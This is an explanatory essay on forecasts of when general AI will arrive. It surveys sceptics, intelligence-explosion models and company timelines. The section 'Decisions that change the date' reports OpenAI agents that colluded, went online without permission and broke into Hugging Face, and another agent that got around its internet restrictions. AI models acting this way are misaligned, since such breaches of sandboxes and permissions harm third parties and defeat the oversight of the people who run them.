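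Brooks also warned against assuming that a machine that does a task well has the related abilities we would expect of a person, and this warning has held up better. If a person can describe a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park, we can safely assume they also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether people can eat it. Current models can answer those questions too, but people can still make the same mistake at a higher level, for example by assuming that a model that can prove a theorem could also run a shop. Wiblin judges that AI managers have progressed from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" in experiments where they have been running a real shop and a real café, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

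Language models also still lack an important part of what Brooks calls "ongoing existence". They can keep notes, but they mostly stop learning when their training ends, so they don't get better at a job over several months as a new employee does. Researchers call this ability continual learning. A machine would probably need it to do nearly all cognitive work, but wouldn't need purposes of its own, so general AI in that sense could arrive well before anything Brooks would recognise as general AI.

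In January 2018, he predicted that it would take until 2048 to build a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. In 2025, he argued that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands well from videos, because videos don't record touch. This is a plausible reason to expect slow progress in physical work, but several definitions of general AI exclude physical work.

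### The wrong method

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts that machines can learn tacit skills but thinks that language models are learning from the wrong material. In 2024, he compared the data used to train a large model with the data a young child takes in through sight. The model trains on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That amounts to about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or about fifty times as much data as the model receives.

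One objection is that most of those bytes are repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. LeCun replies that a learner needs repetition to discover how the world works. A stronger objection is that children born blind still grow up intelligent, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on the number of bytes. But these children still touch things and move around, and LeCun's main point is that a machine needs a "world model", a way to predict the results of its actions. He wants machines to learn this from video and other sensory data by predicting the important features of a scene, such as where a falling cup will land, rather than every pixel.

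In a January 2022 interview, LeCun gave an unusually clear example of what he thought text couldn't teach. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, he said, the object will move too, but no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it. Little more than a year later, GPT-4 could correctly say what would happen to the object. It may have done so without anything LeCun would accept as a world model, but forecasters should at least be wary of inferring a system's limits from what its training data seem to lack.

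LeCun also argued that a model's errors accumulate because it writes one token at a time. If it can't recover from a mistake, its chance of success shrinks with every step. With an error rate of 1% per step, that chance falls to 50% after 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, it takes 693 steps to fall that far, and more if the model notices and corrects some of its mistakes. Wiblin thinks something like this explains why AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) suddenly became useful at the end of 2025. Developers had added data and computing power until failures at individual steps were rare enough for people to delegate whole projects.

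The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and become unreliable on unusual ones. A child who has learned long multiplication can apply the method to numbers of any length, whereas early language models often got short multiplications right and long ones wrong. Marcus argues that a machine needs explicit symbols and rules as well as a network. He published the article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. According to Wiblin, people kept predicting for one reason or another that deep learning would hit a wall, "but it simply never did."

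Marcus has also made his doubts testable. In 2022, he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that by the end of 2029 AI wouldn't be able to do three of the following five things:

- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions about it reliably
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

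Models have since improved especially fast at programming and mathematics, so the list looks much less safe than it did. The kitchen task still looks difficult. Marcus bet only against general AI by 2029, so he could win and still see it arrive in 2035.

In 2025, he also cited some of the recent progress as support for his view, because leading models now get help from conventional software, for example by writing and running a short program to do a calculation. He has a point. The same progress also shows how quickly developers can supply a missing component if they can add it to existing systems. It makes the claim that "current methods won't reach general AI" hard to assess, since the methods change every year.

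By late 2025, many researchers thought agents couldn't do substantial work until someone solved continual learning or built proper world models. The agents improved within two months, although Wiblin could find practically no progress on either problem. So neither was necessary for useful programming agents. General AI may still need both, along with abilities such as learning from a few examples and original insight, which he lists among the reasons a long wait remains possible.

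Even if current methods fail, general AI could still arrive soon. LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer, and that he didn't really disagree with OpenAI head Sam Altman's dates. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models, and he still thinks that language models won't reach human-level AI.

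The forecast therefore depends on how many new ideas are missing and how fast they come. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that he has seen two or three changes reorganise the whole field in about 15 years, or roughly one every six years. If such changes arrive at random at that rate and general AI needs one more, the chance that it will not have arrived after twenty years is about 4%. If it needs five more, the chance is about 76%. A sceptic who predicts decades needs a reason to think that several ideas are missing, or that they will come more slowly than before.

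### Five per cent in twenty years

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, predicted that general AI would take a long time by comparing how far the field had come in twenty years with how far it still had to go. This method didn't require a theory about which ideas were missing. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he wrote that the parts of the field he knew best had covered about 5–10% of the distance to human ability in that time, without noticeably speeding up. A few veterans at a conference on AI and probability roughly agreed. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos, and human judges thought only 26.7% of its sentences were true.

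He spent the next five years putting the question to other experts. These are some of their answers.

| Expert | Field | Year | Progress towards human level in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 2012 | 5% | Steady |
| Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 2012 | 10% | Steady |
| Claire Cardie | Language | 2013 | 20% | Not given |
| Boi Faltings | Solving problems with constraints | 2013 | Already past human level 20 years earlier | Not given |
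| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 2014 | 5% | Slower |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |

A field that has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years needs another T/f − T years at the same average speed. An answer of 5% over twenty years implies another 380 years, and 10% implies another 180. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and might take many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the formula to his respondents' answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

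The same method gave a much shorter estimate when AI Impacts applied it to answers from machine learning researchers in 2016. The median was 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The researchers gave the same median date when asked directly when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI. But their answers depended heavily on how long they had worked in the field.

| Time in the field | Number of answers | Median wait from 2020 |
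|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. They may also have joined when progress was fast, while the veterans' average includes slower decades. Acceleration would explain the pattern well, and 67% of all respondents said their subfield was speeding up. However, the group of veterans is tiny. AI Impacts also found that people who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a shorter wait than people who answered for a narrow subfield. This is odd, because reaching human level across the whole field should mean reaching it in every part.

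The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a constant pace. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. At a constant pace, the remaining 95% would take another 380 years. If the pace has been doubling every ten years and continues to do so, it would take 39 years, and if the pace doubles every five years, 21. Progress after the first twenty years is 5% in all three cases, so an expert who reports only that total leaves out the most important number, which is how fast the pace is changing.

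Language is the clearest example of this problem. Kautz's estimate of 10% in 2016 implied another 180 years at a constant pace, but hardly anyone would now say that machines are more than 150 years from human ability with language. Kautz had noticed that progress was accelerating, but the formula didn't account for it. Erdil cites Hanson's survey as an example of what goes wrong when forecasters draw a straight line from what AI can currently do.

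Estimates of this kind can also be too optimistic. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success teaches researchers more about what human-level ability involves, so they keep finding that more remains to be done than they had thought. Someone who thought in 1990 that passing a bar exam would require general intelligence would have greatly underestimated how far away general AI was. Hanson guarded against a different bias, the tendency to choose fields that had since done well, by asking about fields as researchers had defined them twenty years earlier.

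His later arguments, which AI Impacts summarises, don't depend on the percentages. He thinks the present boom looks like earlier ones and that progress mostly comes in small steps. If nobody knows how many steps are left, he argues, the field is more likely to be somewhere in the middle than only five years from the end. This is sensible if the evidence about how many steps are left is as poor as he believes. His comparison with earlier booms has become harder to defend, because the AI industry of the 1980s earned at most a few billion dollars a year, whereas Wiblin puts AI companies' revenue at over $50 billion a year by mid-2026.

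### Several bottlenecks instead of one

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, rejects Hanson's method but has also argued that general AI is decades away. He thinks it requires several more broad abilities, including carrying out long plans and coping with messy, unfamiliar situations, and that each will need far more computing. In a 2025 interview, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu argued that developers had gained roughly three such abilities in about a decade: playing games, using language and reasoning at length. Over that time, the computing used for training had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude. By that rough count, each ability took about three orders of magnitude, and limits on money, chips and electricity would allow only about three more before growth slowed sharply. General AI could therefore come soon if it needs only one more ability, but if it needs four, most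 of them would have to come after the slowdown.

Counting abilities in this way is rather arbitrary, since someone could split "reasoning" into five abilities or treat it as part of language. But the argument gives a reason why later discoveries would come more slowly than earlier ones, which a simple objection to language models does not.

Erdil made a more explicit calculation in March 2025. He noted that the brain does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>24</sup> over the first thirty years of life, and that developers already have enough computing power to match both figures. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and he estimated from physical limits that the process couldn't have used more than about 10<sup>45</sup> operations. Developers had so far used at most about 10<sup>30</sup> in total, which left a gap of 15 factors of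 ten. He assumed that the search for the algorithm was equally likely to end anywhere in that gap on a logarithmic scale. He expected developers to cover three of the 15 factors by the end of the decade, so the chance of success by then was 3/15, or 20%. He halved it to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model.

The same assumptions give a much later median. Without the final halving, the 50% point comes after 7.5 factors of ten, so another 4.5 remain after 2030. The median date is about 2044 if each factor takes three years, or 2053 if each takes five. The estimate is loose, because evolution's maximum is a very generous upper limit and developers don't have to search as evolution did. Erdil thought the true chance by 2030 was well above 10%, partly because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training.

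He expects progress to be uneven across tasks. Evolution improved vision and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had very little time to improve scientific ability, so the brain's advantage over an artificial network is probably largest in seeing and handling things. His argument, which builds on an observation by Moravec, implies that scientific reasoning could be easier to automate than many manual jobs.

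AI systems could also take over AI research without becoming expert at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic concerns AI research only. A model that designs better training methods might still get too little practice in fields such as medicine or management, which was Karnofsky's worry. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. Wiblin thinks outsiders still know very little about how much training on tasks with checkable answers improves a model at tasks without them. If the benefit is small, models could become superhuman programmers and remain mediocre managers for years.

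### Sceptics whose dates have moved

Erdil's forecasts are now much nearer than "a few decades". The 2025 interview, from the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, was titled *AGI is still 30 years away*, although Erdil's median for AI that could replace remote workers was about 2045. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's current median for full automation as 2040, and puts his probability of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that would produce systems more competent than any human expert at about 20%. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

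Karpathy's estimate of a decade was short compared with those of Brooks and Hanson. In October 2025, he compared a useful agent to an employee or intern, and said that existing agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well enough and couldn't remember what people taught them. When asked why fixing this would take ten years and not one or fifty, he told Patel that the problems were solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". He based this on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. His estimate would put general AI at around 2035, so readers who thought he considered it unlikely within a few decades had probably paid more attention to his tone than to his date.

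Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to build a team that uses Claude to speed up the research behind the company's large training runs. His new view of coding agents and his move to Anthropic suggest that he expects more from AI in the near future than he did, but neither gives a new date for general AI.

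Wiblin is less of a sceptic, but he also brought his forecast forward by about a year during the first half of 2026, which he thinks was typical of people who follow the subject closely. He still sees a real chance of a slower path that lasts until the mid-2030s. At the sceptical end of the AI industry, he finds people who expect superintelligence in 15 to 25 years, or between 2041 and 2051. A forecast of "not within a few decades" is now later than most of that range.

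### Inventing a machine and putting it to use

Some self-described sceptics mainly predict that society will change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. They gained much more after giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory around the flow of work, which took about forty years. Brooks's essay gives GPS as a more recent example. The United States launched the first GPS satellites in 1978 to guide bombs and nearly cancelled the programme several times. Its military did not generally accept that the system was useful until the early 2000s.

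A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to test it on its own patients, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such delays to be longest where errors are dangerous. These delays affect when people feel the consequences of general AI, but don't by themselves show that nobody will build it soon. For example, a machine can qualify as HLMI even if nobody has adopted it.

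People often combine the question of what AI can do with the question of how quickly companies will adopt it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a "patient" camp in the debate about AI and jobs, which thinks that current technology has fundamental limits and that companies will be slow to adopt it. In a Carnegie paper on the same debate, Tawil puts Narayanan and Kapoor in this camp and says the camp expects it to take more than ten years for AI to reliably complete many work tasks. Some of the camp's reasons, such as brittleness and difficulty with rare cases, are about the technology, but organisational friction among customers would remain even if the technology were perfect.

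The evidence on adoption is mixed. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, which is very fast growth for a product that companies are said to struggle to use. But buying a tool is much easier than reorganising a company around it. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy said in October 2026 that advanced agents could do in weeks what had taken leading experts years, while most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift".

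Slow adoption could delay invention as well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers learn what a system lacks partly by seeing it fail in real use, which they can't do in a hospital or a court until those institutions allow its use. This matters less for AI research, where laboratories can adopt their own models as soon as they finish them, than for a definition of general AI that covers nearly every occupation.

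In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with forecasters who expect general AI within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of general AI, and that such a system would not be normal at all if people deployed it in the near future.

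## The view that general AI is a few years away

Most people who expect general AI within a few years think that AI systems will do much of the remaining research. Better systems speed up AI research, which then produces even better systems. I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. He wrote that a machine far cleverer than people could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

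Other technologies have feedback loops too. Engineers use fast chips to design faster ones, but then they have to build a factory, which takes years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, points out that software has hardly any such delay, because a developer can put an improved model to work on the next improvement almost at once. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. They think that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could compress years of progress into months.

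The paper also estimates how many automated AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as a researcher's working day. That gives 20 million automated researchers, with an allowance for error of a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes models that match human experts at AI research and cost no more to run than today's, and nobody has such models yet.

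### When progress speeds up by itself

Even 20 million researchers might not keep speeding up progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chip designers, for example, have needed more and more people to keep up the same rate of improvement. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

A is software efficiency and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, each doubling of effort is accompanied by λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

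If r is 1.4, a laboratory staffed by people has to double its effort for every 1.4 doublings of efficiency to keep a steady pace. In a laboratory staffed by AI, effort doubles with every doubling of efficiency without any hiring, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This is more than a steady pace requires, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, a steady pace requires effort to double for every 0.7 doublings of efficiency. The AI laboratory's effort grows more slowly than that, so progress slows down.

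The table shows how long nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, would take in a fully automated laboratory if β were 1 and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the paper's figure for the recent pace. Each later doubling would then take 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
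| Third | 6.8 months | 4.5 months | 2.6 months |
| Fifth | 10 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth | 24 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| All nine | 9 years | 3.4 years | 17 months |

Chan and colleagues' own run closely matches the last column. By its end, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the starting pace is slower, with efficiency only tripling each year as older studies found, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the same run takes 29 months.

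This formula can't hold forever, because with r at 1.4 it would fit infinitely many doublings into 19 months. Researchers have to solve some problems in order, chips have limited speed, and r must eventually fall below 1. But a burst of progress is possible even with a low r. If a company went from a few thousand human researchers to the equivalent of millions, its research could speed up a great deal at once, even if the feedback loop couldn't sustain the new pace.

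Nobody knows r precisely. The paper relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. On the table's assumptions, nine doublings would take 25 months at the lower figure and 10 months at the higher. However, the 90% credible intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a loop that fades.

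The estimates could also be wrong in ways that these intervals don't cover. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, but computing power was also growing quickly. If some of the gains depended on that growth, as Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests, r is lower than it looks. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would make r higher. Economists have tested equations of this kind only on industries that grow by a few per cent a year.

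AI systems that do research need chips for experiments as well as for running themselves, and improving their software doesn't produce more chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they may if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The available data don't settle which is true. Full-scale training runs also cause delays, because they can take three months or more however clever the researchers are.

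### From faster coding to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses this loop to forecast dates. In its first stage, AI automates coding. AI then automates "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and after that, improvements in AI speed up further improvement. The first milestone is the "automated coder", which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

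The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the news item *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, the forecast dates moved slightly earlier again.

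By August, the group had also changed its method. The original model extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't speed them up, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at a fixed interval.

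Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19), or 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| Assumption | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
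| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| AI speeds engineers up by only 20% today | May 2029 |

Even if AI barely helps engineers today, the forecast date falls before 2030 as long as the benefit keeps doubling every five months. The evidence for that rate is thin and comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier survey covered 30 of the staff who used the company's coding tool most, so the two groups may not be comparable. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate than the surveys imply, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress had been slower.

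The group's third method is based on revenue. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess what revenue would correspond to an automated coder. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. The agreement would be more reassuring if different people had applied the methods, but the same few forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views.

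They also adjust the model's answers. Brendan Halstead's version gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland likewise expects later dates than his model gives, because it may contain mistakes and developers may run short of training data.

An automated coder also falls short of what the group calls "AGI", a later milestone at which a system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect the step from automated coder to AGI to be faster than the model predicts, in Lifland's case mainly because AI could also help design and manufacture chips. Anyone who doubts the feedback loop can accept the group's date for the automated coder and still expect a long wait for general AI.

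### What the companies expect

AI companies have published similar dates. In September 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic expects that, if current trends hold, models in 2027 will be able to do tasks that take a person weeks. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some heads of leading laboratories expected general AI itself within one to four years.

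Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This forecast extends METR's recent trend, so it has the same problems as that trend.

People inside the laboratories see unreleased models months before anyone else, so their views deserve attention. But they also need investors and staff, who are easier to attract if the company seems about to change the world. Forecasters with less at stake gave lower odds in a pilot study by METR in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. These estimates predate most of the recent progress in coding agents, so they may now be too low.

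### How much AI speeds up research today

Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works with full autonomy. At level 4, Claude "leads" and people supervise from a distance. The share of work at level 4 or above rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume a long wait for general AI should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If the share at Anthropic kept rising at that rate, the company would soon pass the halfway mark in its own research.

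Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters, and outsiders can't check the result. Even if it is accurate, research might speed up only modestly. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. As Claude does more, the work left to people increasingly limits the speed, so a tenfold gain would require Claude to take over 90% of the work.

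Anthropic's other figures show the same bottleneck. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude's working sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Without that wait, the sessions could finish in a fifth of the time, so the company has a strong reason to remove people from the process. But Anthropic reports that Claude isn't yet fully autonomous in any part of the research the company measured, and people still choose the overall direction.

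Estimates of how much AI helps individual workers vary widely, and the highest ones come from the companies.

| Measure | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | Company records |
| Anthropic's survey of its staff, April 2026 | About 4 times | Workers' own estimates |
| METR's survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates |
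| METR's study of software developers | 1.04 to 1.2 times | Measured |

The top figure is almost useless as a measure of research speed, because a model can write eight times as much code without producing eight times as many discoveries. The bottom figure is probably too low, since developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The true figure for research as a whole is probably well below 4.

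The evidence on whether AI can do research, rather than just help with it, is also mixed. An automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. In Anthropic's tests of research judgement, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

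Independent tests have found weaker results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the failure is informative because it came despite successful engineering. The writer Ramez Naam, who also doubts METR's time horizons, looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and found them flat.

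METR has also studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster, but The Decoder reports that AI agents had contributed only a little. People needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% increase in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. This kind of problem should suit AI best, because every attempt can be judged by timing it.

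### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to keep speeding up without more people or chips. They started with a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index and asked how much that model must help researchers for the loop to produce another point.

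They assumed that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both recently grown about threefold a year. Past models suggest that about 15% more effective compute adds one point to the index. So each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive to keep the gains from shrinking. Algorithms then become about 15% more efficient, and the next model gains another point. With a smaller boost to research, each round of this loop adds less than the one before.

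To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the time of the earlier model hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. For the later model, they used the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey and spread it over the 16 points, which gives 9% a point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". If the true speed-up is twofold, as Kokotajlo thinks, the figure is only 4% a point.

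This calculation is rough, as the economists acknowledge. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets, and the assumption of equal growth could easily be wrong. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point is probably worth more than the average one. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests its researchers find them increasingly valuable.

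When an earlier version of the paper came out in July, two of its authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also warned that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether it has begun. Some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which has existed for years, while others use it only for AI that improves itself with no human involvement, which hasn't happened.

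The evidence for a faster pace has strengthened since. In September, Anthropic had not yet found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and judged that the company's internal use of AI was probably contributing. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic now says it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". They also note that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday, though this measures how much AI the company uses and is little evidence of how much it gains.

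But a lasting twofold speed-up wouldn't by itself show that the loop is self-sustaining, because Anthropic has also been adding computing power and staff. Testing the loop would require knowing how fast Anthropic's models would have improved with those held constant, and the company hasn't published enough to calculate that.

### Faster at what

A loop can sustain itself without leading to general AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help it do other valuable work. The loop needs only narrow abilities, so it could keep speeding up while broad ones lagged behind. This is a more exact version of Karnofsky's and Tadepalli's worry about practice.

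The loop could also stop after a few large gains, which the economists call a "growth spurt". Suppose that half of a training run's cost comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI makes the first process free, the run still costs half as much as before. Other gains are limited too. A program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can only become twice as fast, no matter how many AI researchers work on it.

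Progress in narrow skills may still spread to other skills. An AI system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while it works. Either would help with much more than algorithms, and continual learning is one of the main abilities sceptics say is missing. People who expect general AI within a few years are partly betting that automated researchers will find such methods before they run out of easy improvements.

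### Decisions that change the date

How soon general AI arrives also depends on how soon developers and governments want it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

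In September, OpenAI found that an agent had got around its internet restrictions during training. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. A chart of computing power or test scores would not show these events until after they happened.

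In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. President Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". So far, the pauses have lasted weeks, and Anthropic released new versions of its two leading models in November. Delays this short hardly affect a forecast whose plausible dates are years apart, but a longer agreement could change it a great deal. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

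Local opposition can slow development too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Forecasts can also influence decisions about AI development. Vice President JD Vance reportedly read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, and referred to its warnings. A government that believes such a warning may act in a way that makes the predicted date wrong, and investors may respond by paying for chips that speed up development.

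The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes its forecasts clearer, but readers have to estimate for themselves how likely politics is to slow development. For example, Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if development stays at full speed. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of full-speed development, and a 20% chance of an automated coder by then without it, should put the overall chance at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

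## Whether expert forecasts of AI have been accurate

Halstead's adjustments show that forecasts of general AI depend on someone's judgement even when a model produces the numbers. Readers who can't check the reasoning behind a forecast can still look at how well experts have predicted AI before. AI researchers have answered nearly the same questions in four surveys over eight years, and the dates for some of their shorter-term forecasts have passed.

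### What AI researchers have predicted since 2016

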